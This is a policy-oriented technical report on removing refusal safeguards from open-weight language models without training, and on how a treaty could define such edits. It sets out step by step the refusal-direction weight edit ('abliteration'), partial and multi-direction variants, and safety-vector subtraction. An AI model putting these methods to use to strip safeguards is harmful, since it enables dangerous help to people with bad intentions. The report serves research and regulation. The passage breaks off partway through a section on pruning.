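# Removing AI safeguards by editing weights without training, and how a treaty could cover it

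## Model weights, refusal training and rules about changing weights

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by doing arithmetic with billions of stored numbers called weights. Companies that build chat models usually train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and the result of that training is stored in the weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can change them, either by training the model further or by computing new values from a formula and writing them in. Researchers showed in 2024 that a simple edit of the second kind can remove most refusals from many chat models. Several laws and draft treaties on advanced AI regulate training, so they may not cover an edit that involves none. Anyone drafting an international agreement on AI has to decide whether to accept that gap.

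### Weights, the forward pass and the residual stream

Weights are the numbers, fixed after training, that determine how a model turns input into output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network. For example, if a node receives the numbers 2 and 3 through connections with weights 0.5 and −1, its output is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. If the second weight is changed to 1, the same inputs give 4. The larger of the two models that OpenAI released for download in August 2025 has 116.8 billion weights (counting similar stored values), according to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025).

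A forward pass is one run of this arithmetic from input to output. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to each score and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and only two continuations are possible, "Paris" with a score of 2 and "Lyon" with a score of 0. The formula gives "Paris" a probability of 0.88 and "Lyon" 0.12. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the next pass. Ordinary use of a finished model, which engineers call inference, consists only of forward passes, which don't change the weights.

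Most current language models are transformers, a design in which every token carries a running vector (an ordered list of numbers) through the layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something and adds its output back. This vector is the residual stream. Later work credits the idea of treating it as the model's central channel to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write what happens in one layer as two additions, where x is the vector of the current token:

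x̃ = x + Attn(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

"Attn" is the attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and "MLP" is a small network that works on each token separately. If the vector had only three numbers, a token might start as (1, 0, 2). Attention adds (0, 1, −1), which makes (1, 1, 1), and the MLP adds (2, 0, 0), which makes (3, 1, 1). In gpt-oss-120b the vector has 2,880 numbers and there are 36 layers, so the final vector is the starting one plus 72 additions. Because layers only add, what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

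### Training by gradient

To find a model's weights, training needs examples, an error score that measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and a gradient, which is a calculation of how to change each weight to reduce that score.

A model with a single weight, w, can illustrate a training step. The model multiplies its input by w, which starts at 3. For an input of 2 the model outputs 6, but the correct output in the training example is 10. If the error is the square of the gap, it is 16. By calculus, the slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, and the minus sign means that a larger w would lower the error. Training moves w in the direction opposite to the slope, by a small fraction of the slope's size. With a fraction of 0.1, w becomes 3 + 1.6 = 4.6, the output becomes 9.2 and the error falls to 0.64. A second step brings w to 4.92 and the error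 below 0.03.

A real training run does this for all the weights together, repeatedly, on a vast amount of text. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 AI chips.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train models in stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text produces a base model, which has broad knowledge, continues whatever text it receives and rarely refuses. Post-training then shapes how the model responds to people and is the source of most refusals.

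The simplest method of refusal training is to write good replies by hand and train the model to reproduce them. In another common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs and the model then trains on the ratings (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, second update to the *International AI Safety Report*). Suppose a prompt asks for the recipe for a nerve agent, and the model produces one reply that starts on the recipe and another that declines. The raters prefer the refusal, so training adjusts the weights to make the tokens that open a refusal more probable after similar prompts, and the tokens that open a recipe less probable. After many such examples, the model also declines dangerous requests that were not in the training data. Developers usually add adversarial training, in which they write prompts meant to trick the model into complying and train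 it to refuse those as well. For the gpt-oss models, OpenAI used a variant called deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

Refusal training does not delete what a model knows. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a way to make models resist misuse even when they have dangerous knowledge, and they discuss removing harmful material from the pre-training data as a separate measure. OpenAI used both measures on its open models. It filtered the pre-training text, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and later trained the models to refuse. Someone who removes a model's refusals therefore gets access to whatever it learned in pre-training, which matters more for some models than for others.

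Refusals are also unreliable in models whose weights haven't been changed. According to the same update, sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts got past the safeguards of leading models about half the time.

### Which safeguards travel with a download

For the purposes of a treaty, a safeguard is anything that keeps a model from giving harmful help. When a company runs a model on its own computers, the refusals in the weights are only one of several safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, content processing and other components. A hosted system may have one filter that checks each request before it reaches the model and another that checks the reply, and the company can watch for suspicious accounts and close them. The company runs these safeguards as separate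 programs and procedures, and no part of them is in the weights.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The download includes the model's refusals, because they are part of the weights, but not the filters or account monitoring. In the nerve-agent example, a hosted system might stop the exchange at the incoming filter, at the model's own refusal or at the outgoing filter. On a private computer, only the refusal remains unless the user installs a filter, which a user with bad intentions will not do.

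*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for testing open models with their safeguards removed, sorts safeguards by how much control over the model's surroundings they require. Access restrictions cannot apply to weights that are already public, and anyone who runs the weights directly can bypass controls on input and output. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats protections at the point of deployment as largely unavailable after release. It comes from the Beijing-based organization Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models. OpenAI warns developers that they may have to add their own safeguards to match those in its hosted products.

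Release is also permanent. A hosting site can take a model down, which deters casual users, but no developer can recall the copies on private disks. Open weights do have benefits. Researchers can study them, hospitals can run them without sending patient data anywhere, and developers with little money can adapt them to languages that large companies neglect.

Until recently, most discussion of how people strip safeguards from open models concerned fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, since ordinary, harmless data sometimes erodes refusals. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and skill. An edit that needs no fine-tuning weakens the fine-tuning part of that argument,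 but a person still needs the hardware to run the model.

### Defining training as a change of weights

A government that wants to limit the development of more powerful AI needs a definition of development that inspectors can apply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs, while people could keep using existing models. Monitoring would start by determining whether a set of chips is running existing models or training new ones.

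Checking whether weights change is an obvious way to distinguish training from inference, since training changes them and inference does not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates several signs that an inspector could observe from outside, but these are weaker. The pattern of traffic between chips in a server may not help, because training and inference both benefit from splitting work across chips in similar ways. The size of a computing job is also a poor guide, because a state that controls all its chips can break one large job into many small, innocent-looking ones. Comparing two copies of a model's weights, by contrast, gives a definite answer about whether they differ.

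A definition based on changes to weights would also be hard to evade with new methods, because it would cover any method that changes them. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues worry that a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to invent methods that technically escape it. Their own draft applies the change test in its definition of the methods used to create frontier models, which excludes techniques, such as prompting, that do not alter a trained model's parameters. Its definition of a "training run" is stricter, requiring that the process optimize the parameters, by gradients or by some other method of search or learning.

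Read literally, though, "changing weights" includes a lot of routine engineering. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model takes up less memory. Pruning deletes weights the model can do without, or sets them to zero. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into a single model, for instance by averaging them.

At 16 bits per weight, the larger gpt-oss model would fill about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI stores most of the weights at 4.25 bits each, which reduces the file to about 65 gigabytes and lets the model run on a single 80-gigabyte chip. OpenAI carried out post-training with this rounding in place, but people also quantize finished models without any training. If every such change counted as training, a firm that shrank a model to fit a laptop would need the same permission as a firm building a new one, and inspectors would have to process a lot of paperwork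 about trivial changes. So drafters have good reason to want a non-learning exemption, a clause that frees weight changes such as quantization, pruning and merging from rules on AI training.

Some changes that fit such a clause remove safeguards. In the earlier example of a model with one weight, gradient steps moved the weight from 3 towards 5, but anyone who can divide 10 by 2 can write in 5 directly. This is a closed-form edit, a weight change computed from a formula without repeated improvement. Arditi and colleagues found such a formula for refusal. It changes the weights so that they can no longer write one particular direction into the residual stream, and it requires neither gradient-based optimization nor examples of harmful answers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* describes the method as "training-free". Pruning and merging can also weaken refusals if someone chooses which weights to prune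 or which models to merge with that aim.

Hobbyist developers who took up the method in 2024 named it "abliteration", a blend of "ablation", the technical word for removing a component, and "obliterate". Academics now use the word too. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compares four abliteration tools on sixteen models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* puts the number of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the thousands, though "uncensored" also covers models fine-tuned to remove refusals.

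Scher and colleagues argue that no one can "manually adjust an AI's weights to give it a particular goal". Abliteration is consistent with this claim because it installs no goal, but it shows that people can remove a trained behaviour by hand. A treaty that covers only learning would exempt such an edit. Whether that is a gap depends on the purpose of the exemption. Abliteration arguably qualifies if the purpose is to exempt edits that add no new capability, since the model learns nothing from it, but not if the purpose is to exempt harmless edits. Drafters who want to exempt only harmless changes would have to mention safeguards in the treaty.

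## Removing the refusal direction from a model's weights

The best-known edit of this kind is based on the finding that a chat model's residual stream shifts in a consistent direction when the model reads a request it is about to refuse. A model that cannot write along that direction rarely refuses. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) previewed the finding in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, posted on 27 April 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The full paper followed in June, and Arditi and colleagues presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Much of the later research on refusal either builds on their formula or disputes their account of why it works.

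### Finding the direction

The numbers that a model computes during a forward pass are its activations. Unlike the weights, they differ from one input to the next. To find the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the residual stream before the model began its reply. They averaged the vectors in each set and subtracted one average from the other:

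d = (average vector for harmful requests) − (average vector for harmless requests)

Researchers call this a difference in means. Dividing d by its length gives a vector r of length 1 that points in the same direction.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. Two harmful requests produce the vectors (4, 6) and (6, 6), which average (5, 6), and two harmless requests produce (1, 2) and (3, 2), which average (2, 2). The difference d between the averages is (3, 4). Its length is 5, by Pythagoras's theorem, so r is (0.6, 0.8). To measure how far a vector extends along r, one multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products. This gives 7.2 and 8.4 for the harmful vectors and 2.2 and 3.4 for the harmless ones, so the measurement separates the two groups.

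Averaging cancels most of what is specific to a single request, such as its topic, but it cannot separate properties that nearly always occur together. Chat models refuse most plainly harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the difference might reflect refusal, harmfulness or a mixture of the two. Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect, and they leave open whether it represents something else, such as danger.

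The formula also gives a different vector for each layer and token where activations can be recorded. Arditi and colleagues therefore tested these vectors on further requests and kept the one that suppressed refusals well without disturbing the model's other behaviour.

### Testing whether the direction causes refusal

A direction can separate two groups of requests without influencing the replies, so Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction had a causal role by intervening in running models in two ways.

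They first removed the direction by subtracting, at every layer, the part of the residual stream that lay along r. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests. Refusals fell sharply, and many of the replies were unsafe. In the other test, they gave the models harmless requests and added d to the residual stream. In the example with two numbers, adding d moves the average harmless vector, (2, 2), to the average harmful one, (5, 6). The models then refused requests they would normally have answered. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the benefits of yoga for physical health.

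The removal test indicates that the models need the direction to refuse, and the addition test indicates that the direction is enough to produce a refusal. Arditi and colleagues got both results in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. The models belonged to the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, which come from four companies, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training. The paper does not establish whether the pattern holds in much larger models or in proprietary ones.

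### The formula for the weight edit

Removing the direction from activations requires extra code that intervenes in every forward pass. Arditi and colleagues showed that a one-time change to the weights has the same effect. Each component that writes to the residual stream does so through a matrix, which is a rectangular table of weights. The edit replaces each such matrix, W, with a new one, W':

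W' = W − r rᵀ W

The symbols have the following meanings:

- W is the original matrix. It turns the component's internal numbers into the vector that the component adds to the residual stream.
- r is the refusal direction, written as a column of numbers with length 1.
- rᵀ is the same list of numbers written as a row. Multiplying rᵀ by W gives, for each input to the matrix, the amount that this input contributes along r.
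- r rᵀ W is a matrix of the same size as W that produces only the part of the output that lies along r.
- W' is what remains after subtracting that part.

Suppose r = (0.6, 0.8) and a component is about to write (2, 1). The amount along r is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, so the part of the output along r is 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6). The new vector's amount along r is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

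The edit removes the component along r from every output the matrix can produce. If W has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), the input (1, 0) produces (2, 1). The formula gives a W' with the rows (0.8, −0.48) and (−0.6, 0.36). The input (1, 0) now produces (0.8, −0.6), which matches the earlier calculation. The input (0, 1) used to produce (0, 1) and now produces (−0.48, 0.36), which also has no component along r.

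A line of algebra shows that no input can get around the edit. The amount that the edited matrix writes along r is rᵀW' = rᵀW − (rᵀr) rᵀW. Because r has length 1, rᵀr equals 1, so the two terms cancel and the result is zero whatever the input. Once every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and any constants that the components add, have been edited in the same way, nothing in the model can write along r, and later layers that used that signal receive zero instead. An instruction to stop refusing is less reliable, because other instructions can outweigh it.

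The toy case exaggerates the damage because, with only two numbers, removing one direction leaves every output on a single line. A residual stream of 2,880 numbers keeps 2,879 independent directions. This helps explain how an edit can greatly change a model's refusals while changing little else, but it doesn't guarantee that result, since the model may also use the removed direction for other purposes. All four weights changed in the toy matrix, and in a real model the edit also changes most of the weights in the matrices it touches, many only slightly. The edited model is an ordinary model file that runs on the same software as the original, with no added code.

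### Effects on refusals and on other abilities

Arditi and colleagues tested the weight edit on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests for which the edited model produced the harmful content. It has two columns because chat models often run with a system prompt, which is text that the operator places before the conversation. The unedited models complied with fewer than one in ten requests.

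| Edited model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt includes lengthy instructions to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's does little more than describe the model as a helpful assistant. The edited Llama 2 models evidently still followed those instructions much of the time. The right-hand column matters more for misuse, because people who run a model on their own computers choose the system prompt themselves.

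Arditi and colleagues ran the edited models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to find out what else had changed. Llama 3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Most of the other models also stayed within the margin of error on tests like these.

TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite popular but false answers, was the exception. Scores on it fell consistently, for example from 61.8% to 59.5% for Llama 3 70B. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and similar subjects, which are close to what models refuse to discuss. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later removed the difference-in-means direction from seven models, most of them newer, and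 measured larger losses on the same test, between 3.0 and 8.3 percentage points. So the direction affects more than refusals of dangerous requests, even if the loss is small compared with the change in refusals.

These results come from models that answer immediately. Many current models first write out a chain of reasoning, and whether they refuse may depend on that reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that removing a refusal direction raised harmful compliance in all four reasoning models tested. However, the method worked less reliably than in earlier chat models and did more damage to the models' other abilities.

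### What the method leaves out and what it still uses

The difference-in-means edit lacks most of what training needs. It uses no loss function (a score of the model's error), no gradients and no repeated updates. The edit is closed-form, meaning that a formula gives the final weights directly. Applying it again with the same r would change nothing, because the weights would have no component along r left to subtract.

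The method uses example requests that someone has to supply and sort into harmful and harmless, so it involves human judgement. It needs no harmful answers, whereas fine-tuning a model to comply normally requires them. It also needs forward passes, first to record activations and then to compare the candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost at under $5.

Comparing candidate directions is the step that looks most like training, because each candidate gets a score and the best one determines the edit. With a short list of candidates, this is a modest selection step, but it makes it less clear that the whole procedure, and not just the formula, has no loss function. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts a process as training if it optimizes parameters by any method of search, so this step could affect whether the edit counts as training.

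### One direction or several

The title of the 2024 paper says that refusal is mediated by a single direction. Later researchers have disputed this, and part of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that removing a single direction is enough to suppress most refusals with the claim that only one such direction exists. The 2024 experiments support the first claim but do not establish the second, because Arditi and colleagues looked for directions in only one way.

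Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions using gradient steps instead of averaging activations. They started from a random direction and, leaving the model's weights unchanged, adjusted it so that removing it would suppress refusals of harmful requests, adding it would produce refusals of harmless ones, and the model would otherwise change as little as possible. Removing the resulting directions suppressed refusals about as well as removing the difference in means, with a 40% smaller drop in TruthfulQA performance on average.

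Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction made by adding together a few basic directions, each multiplied by a number that is zero or greater. For example, the basic directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate all directions that point up and to the right, including (0.6, 0.8). Each direction in a concept cone must control refusal by itself. They found cones with up to five basic directions in all the models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as the number of basic directions grew, though larger models seemed to support larger cones.

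A cone's directions could still all reflect a single mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one basic direction can weaken the signal along another in later layers, even though the two are at right angles. They therefore set a stricter test, under which two directions are independent only if removing either leaves the model's activations just as closely aligned with the other. Several directions passed, and each suppressed refusals well above chance. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the difference in means alone, whereas removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not.

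This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, but all the directions Wollschläger and colleagues found were solutions to the same task, as they note. They guided the search with sample replies from models whose difference-in-means direction they had already removed or added. A search with other targets might find different directions.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that removing or adding a single direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training. Further directions brought little or no improvement, and different methods of calculation produced different directions that worked about equally well. This fits both earlier results, since many directions can exist even if any one of them is enough. But when the prompt told the model to refuse everything, including questions about physics,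 removing the safety direction had little effect, and even five directions derived from general refusals did not give reliable control. Wang and colleagues tested only two models, with about 3 and 8 billion weights.

The refusal direction also depends on what kind of request the model is refusing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, requests too vague to answer and requests for things the model cannot do. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Two directions that score 0.6 are about 53 degrees apart.

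Despite these differences, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until it refused nearly everything. The style of refusal varied, with some directions producing warnings about the law and others producing expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues explain this using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features. They found a small core of features common to the different kinds of refusal, and a larger set specific to one or a few kinds.

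Removal gave less uniform results. On a common pool of prompts, removing the direction for a single category usually turned only a minority of refusals into answers, and in Gemma 2 9B never more than about 14%. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 70% to 87% of refusals into answers across the three models, which supports the view that the different kinds of refusal have much in common. The paper also reports that removing a safety-derived direction eliminated most refusals of the safety type, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures for some safety categories in the common pool. Some of the variation may be noise, because each direction came from only 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts.

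The refusal direction also varies by language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the direction for Belarusian is close to the English one, while the direction for Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, is almost at right angles to the English one at the layer used for comparison. The model does represent refusal in Bashkir, but the signal was strongest in later layers. An edit based on English requests may therefore leave some refusals in other languages intact.

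Current evidence suggests that removing one well-chosen direction is enough to suppress most safety refusals in many small and medium-sized chat models, and that other single directions would also work. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) briefly reviews the literature and similarly concludes that an edit does not necessarily have to remove every dimension in which a model represents refusal. Some of the studies it reviews report better results from removing several directions, so whether one is enough for a particular model remains an open question.

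### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

As noted above, the difference in means cannot separate refusal from harmfulness. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues tried to separate them by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared the model's activations at two points in the input. At the last token of the user's request, activations for the accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn, they resembled those for other accepted requests. This suggests that the model represents harmfulness at the earlier point and its coming refusal at the later one.

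Zhao and colleagues computed a direction at each point and compared their effects. Adding either direction to a harmless request could make the model refuse, so they could not tell the two apart by refusals alone. They then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", even though it made the model refuse the same request without the question.

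If this is right, a model that has lost its refusal direction may still represent a request as harmful but answer it anyway. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal stayed largely unchanged in models that others had fine-tuned to comply, and they propose using it to detect dangerous requests. As with other filters, anyone who runs the model privately can leave out this detector. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together to make safeguards harder to break.

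A later paper, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), casts some doubt on how Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness. It computed the harmfulness direction in the same way for 75 training runs. In 71 of them, a request's position along that direction depended mainly on the request's last token, such as a full stop or a question mark, which makes it a poor measure of harm. The test with the appended question is stronger evidence because it changes the model's stated judgement, but it is still uncertain how cleanly models separate harmfulness from refusal.

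### Why a rule should not name one operation

Research on the geometry of refusal shows that a treaty clause would be too narrow in several ways if it only described this edit, for instance by prohibiting anyone from "projecting the refusal direction out of a model's weights".

A model can have more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found directions, at right angles to the difference in means, whose removal also suppresses refusals. A developer who removed one of these could truthfully say that the edit did not project out the direction Arditi and colleagues described. A treaty clause that defined the direction by its formula would miss directions found by other means, and one that referred to a single direction might miss an edit that removed three.

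The word "projecting" causes a similar problem. In the toy case, a developer could subtract 90% of the component along r instead of all of it. The output (2, 1) would then become (0.92, −0.44), which still has a component of 0.2 along r. This is not strictly a projection, but in some models it might suppress almost as many refusals as a full projection would. Wollschläger and colleagues also tested subtracting a fixed amount along the direction, a different operation that also led models to comply with harmful requests. A drafter could list each variant, but researchers would always find new ones before the list was updated.

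A clause that named the operation without mentioning refusal would also be too broad, because the formula W' = W − r rᵀ W works with any direction. Researchers remove directions to learn what a model uses them for, and a developer might remove one to correct an unwanted behavior. Even an edit aimed at refusals can have a legitimate purpose, because models sometimes refuse harmless questions. In experiments by Joad and colleagues, removing a safety direction eliminated almost all of these mistaken refusals, but also many justified ones.

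A treaty could instead define the regulated act by its result. A safety-relevant edit would then be any weight change that materially weakens a model's safeguards, whatever the method. This definition would cover the difference-in-means edit, variants that use other directions, and partial removal, but only if the edited model refuses substantially fewer harmful requests. Drafters would still have to decide how large a loss of refusals is material, but they would not have to wait for researchers to agree on how many refusal directions a model has.

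## Subtracting task vectors, pruning and merging

A definition based on results would also have to cover edits that don't involve a refusal direction. Someone can weaken refusals by subtracting one model's weights from another's, setting selected weights to zero or blending two models. Engineers make the same edits for ordinary reasons and sometimes weaken refusals without noticing. Some of these edits reuse the product of an earlier training run, which makes it harder to say whether they involve learning.

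### Task vectors and negation

A task vector is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it started from. If θ stands for the full list of a model's weights, the task vector τ is:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(start)

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the idea. They found that adding τ to a model tends to improve it at the task and that subtracting τ, which they call negation, tends to make it worse. The edited weights after negation are:

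θ(new) = θ − λτ

The number λ sets how much of the vector to subtract. Ilharco and colleagues chose it by testing different values on held-out examples.

In their main language experiment, they made GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, less toxic by first making a copy of it more toxic. They fine-tuned the copy on online comments with high toxicity scores, after which an automatic classifier rated 57% of its outputs as toxic. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model and measured the toxicity of 1,000 outputs. The table compares this edit with some alternatives. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

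| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Random vector applied | 4.8% | 16.4 |

The random vector had the same magnitude as the task vector but did nothing, so the effect depends on the direction the weights move, not only the distance. Training the model to get worse at predicting toxic comments removed the toxicity by destroying the model. Subtracting task vectors also worked on image classifiers. In the largest one, it cut average accuracy on eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on a general test fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

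Negation has worked less well on a larger language model. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) tested it on Llama 2 7B and found that plain task vectors did not reduce toxicity effectively. According to the paper, this is because the toxic vector shares components with the vectors for other tasks, so subtracting enough of it to remove the toxicity also damages reasoning and general knowledge. Filtering out the shared components, with the help of seven other fine-tuned models, gave better results.

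### Isolating a vector for safety

The obvious way to apply negation to refusals is to take a chat model and subtract the task vector that leads to it from its base model. Subtracting the whole vector removes the trained refusals, but also everything else that post-training added, such as the habit of answering questions. Suppose a base model has only two weights, (1.0, 2.0), and post-training changes them to (1.4, 1.5). The task vector is (0.4, −0.5). Subtracting all of it from the chat model gives (1.0, 2.0), which is the base model. Subtracting half of it gives (1.2, 1.75), a blend of the two models.

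*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested such blends using Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each merged with its own base model. Scores on a test of toxic output worsened as the base model's proportion grew, then levelled off near the base model's score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, which fits the earlier point that refusal training leaves knowledge in place. The paper argues that merging adds no new risk, because the base model is already public and a blend is at least as safe as the base model. This argument fails for a chat model whose developer never published the base model. It also doesn't account for the possibility that a blend follows instructions better than a base model, which would make it more useful to someone with bad intentions.

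Removing only the safeguards requires a vector for safety alone. In the example, the post-training change might consist of (0.4, −0.1) for helpfulness and (0, −0.4) for refusals. Subtracting only the second part from the chat model gives (1.4, 1.9), which keeps the helpfulness. But the weights alone don't determine this split, because (0.4, −0.5) is also the sum of (0.1, −0.3) and (0.3, −0.2), and of infinitely many other pairs.

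In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) set out to restore refusals that chat models had lost during harmless fine-tuning. They note that common training methods optimize helpfulness and safety together, so the difference between a chat model's weights and its base model's weights mixes the two. To separate them, they fine-tuned a copy of the chat model on a small set of harmful questions with compliant answers. The copy stayed helpful but lost its refusals, so subtracting its weights from the chat model's gives a vector that mostly represents safety.

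In the two-weight example, the compliant copy would be (1.4, 1.9), and subtracting it from the chat model would give the safety vector, (1.4, 1.5) − (1.4, 1.9) = (0, −0.4). Suppose someone then fine-tunes the chat model on mathematics and gets (1.7, 1.7). The first weight has risen by 0.3, as intended, but the second has risen by 0.2, which cancels half of the safety vector. Adding that half back gives (1.7, 1.5), which restores the refusals without undoing the mathematics training.

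Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on versions of Llama 2 7B that they had fine-tuned on ordinary data: instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, computer code, and mathematics. On three existing sets of harmful questions, the original chat model gave harmful answers about 1.5% of the time. Fine-tuning that trained only a small add-on to the weights raised the average to 18.6%, and adding the safety vector lowered it to 5.1%. Fine-tuning all the weights raised it to 9.2%, and adding the vector lowered it to 1.5%. The models' performance on their fine-tuning tasks fell by an average of about 2.4% in the first case and 0.5% in the second. The tests covered only one small model, and GPT-4 judged which answers were harmful.

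Others have used similar arithmetic to make models safer. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-Offs in LLMs* (Thakkar et al., 2024) combined an alignment vector with vectors for medicine and finance to produce specialist versions of Llama 3 that were safer and about as capable. *LSSF* (2026) also starts from a copy fine-tuned on harmful answers, but adds back only the main components of the reversed vector.

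Probably no vector isolates safety completely. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a set of directions in the weights that encodes only safety, in five models with up to 7 billion weights. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and extracted the directions of greatest change. They then fine-tuned models on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each change that lay along those directions. This preserved more of the mathematical skill than keeping random directions did, but also more of the harmfulness. Removing the directions from a model fine-tuned on a mixture of the two kinds of data reduced both. The same happened when the researchers started from models trained only on safe answers.

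These results are consistent with the success of the safety vector, since a vector can strongly affect refusals and still affect other things a little. But they suggest that such an edit will usually have some side effects.

Anyone who can add a safety vector can also subtract it. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists this as a risk of misuse. Subtracting the vector from the chat model that produced it achieves very little. In the example, (1.4, 1.5) − (0, −0.4) = (1.4, 1.9), which is the compliant copy that someone had to train to compute the vector. Subtracting the vector from a different model with the same architecture is more useful to an attacker, because that model then needs no fine-tuning of its own.

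### Finding the weights that refusals depend on

Researchers have also looked for individual weights that matter for refusals and little else. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues searched for them in the 7-billion and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 chat, using methods engineers had developed to make models smaller.

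Ordinary pruning scores each weight by its importance to the model and deletes the weights with the lowest scores. Wei and colleagues scored every weight twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on replies to ordinary instructions. One of their scoring methods multiplies a weight by its gradient, which estimates how much the model's error would change if the weight were zero. Computing gradients is the central calculation of training, but this method takes no training step because it doesn't move any weight along its gradient. Another method multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the signals that reach it, which requires only forward passes.

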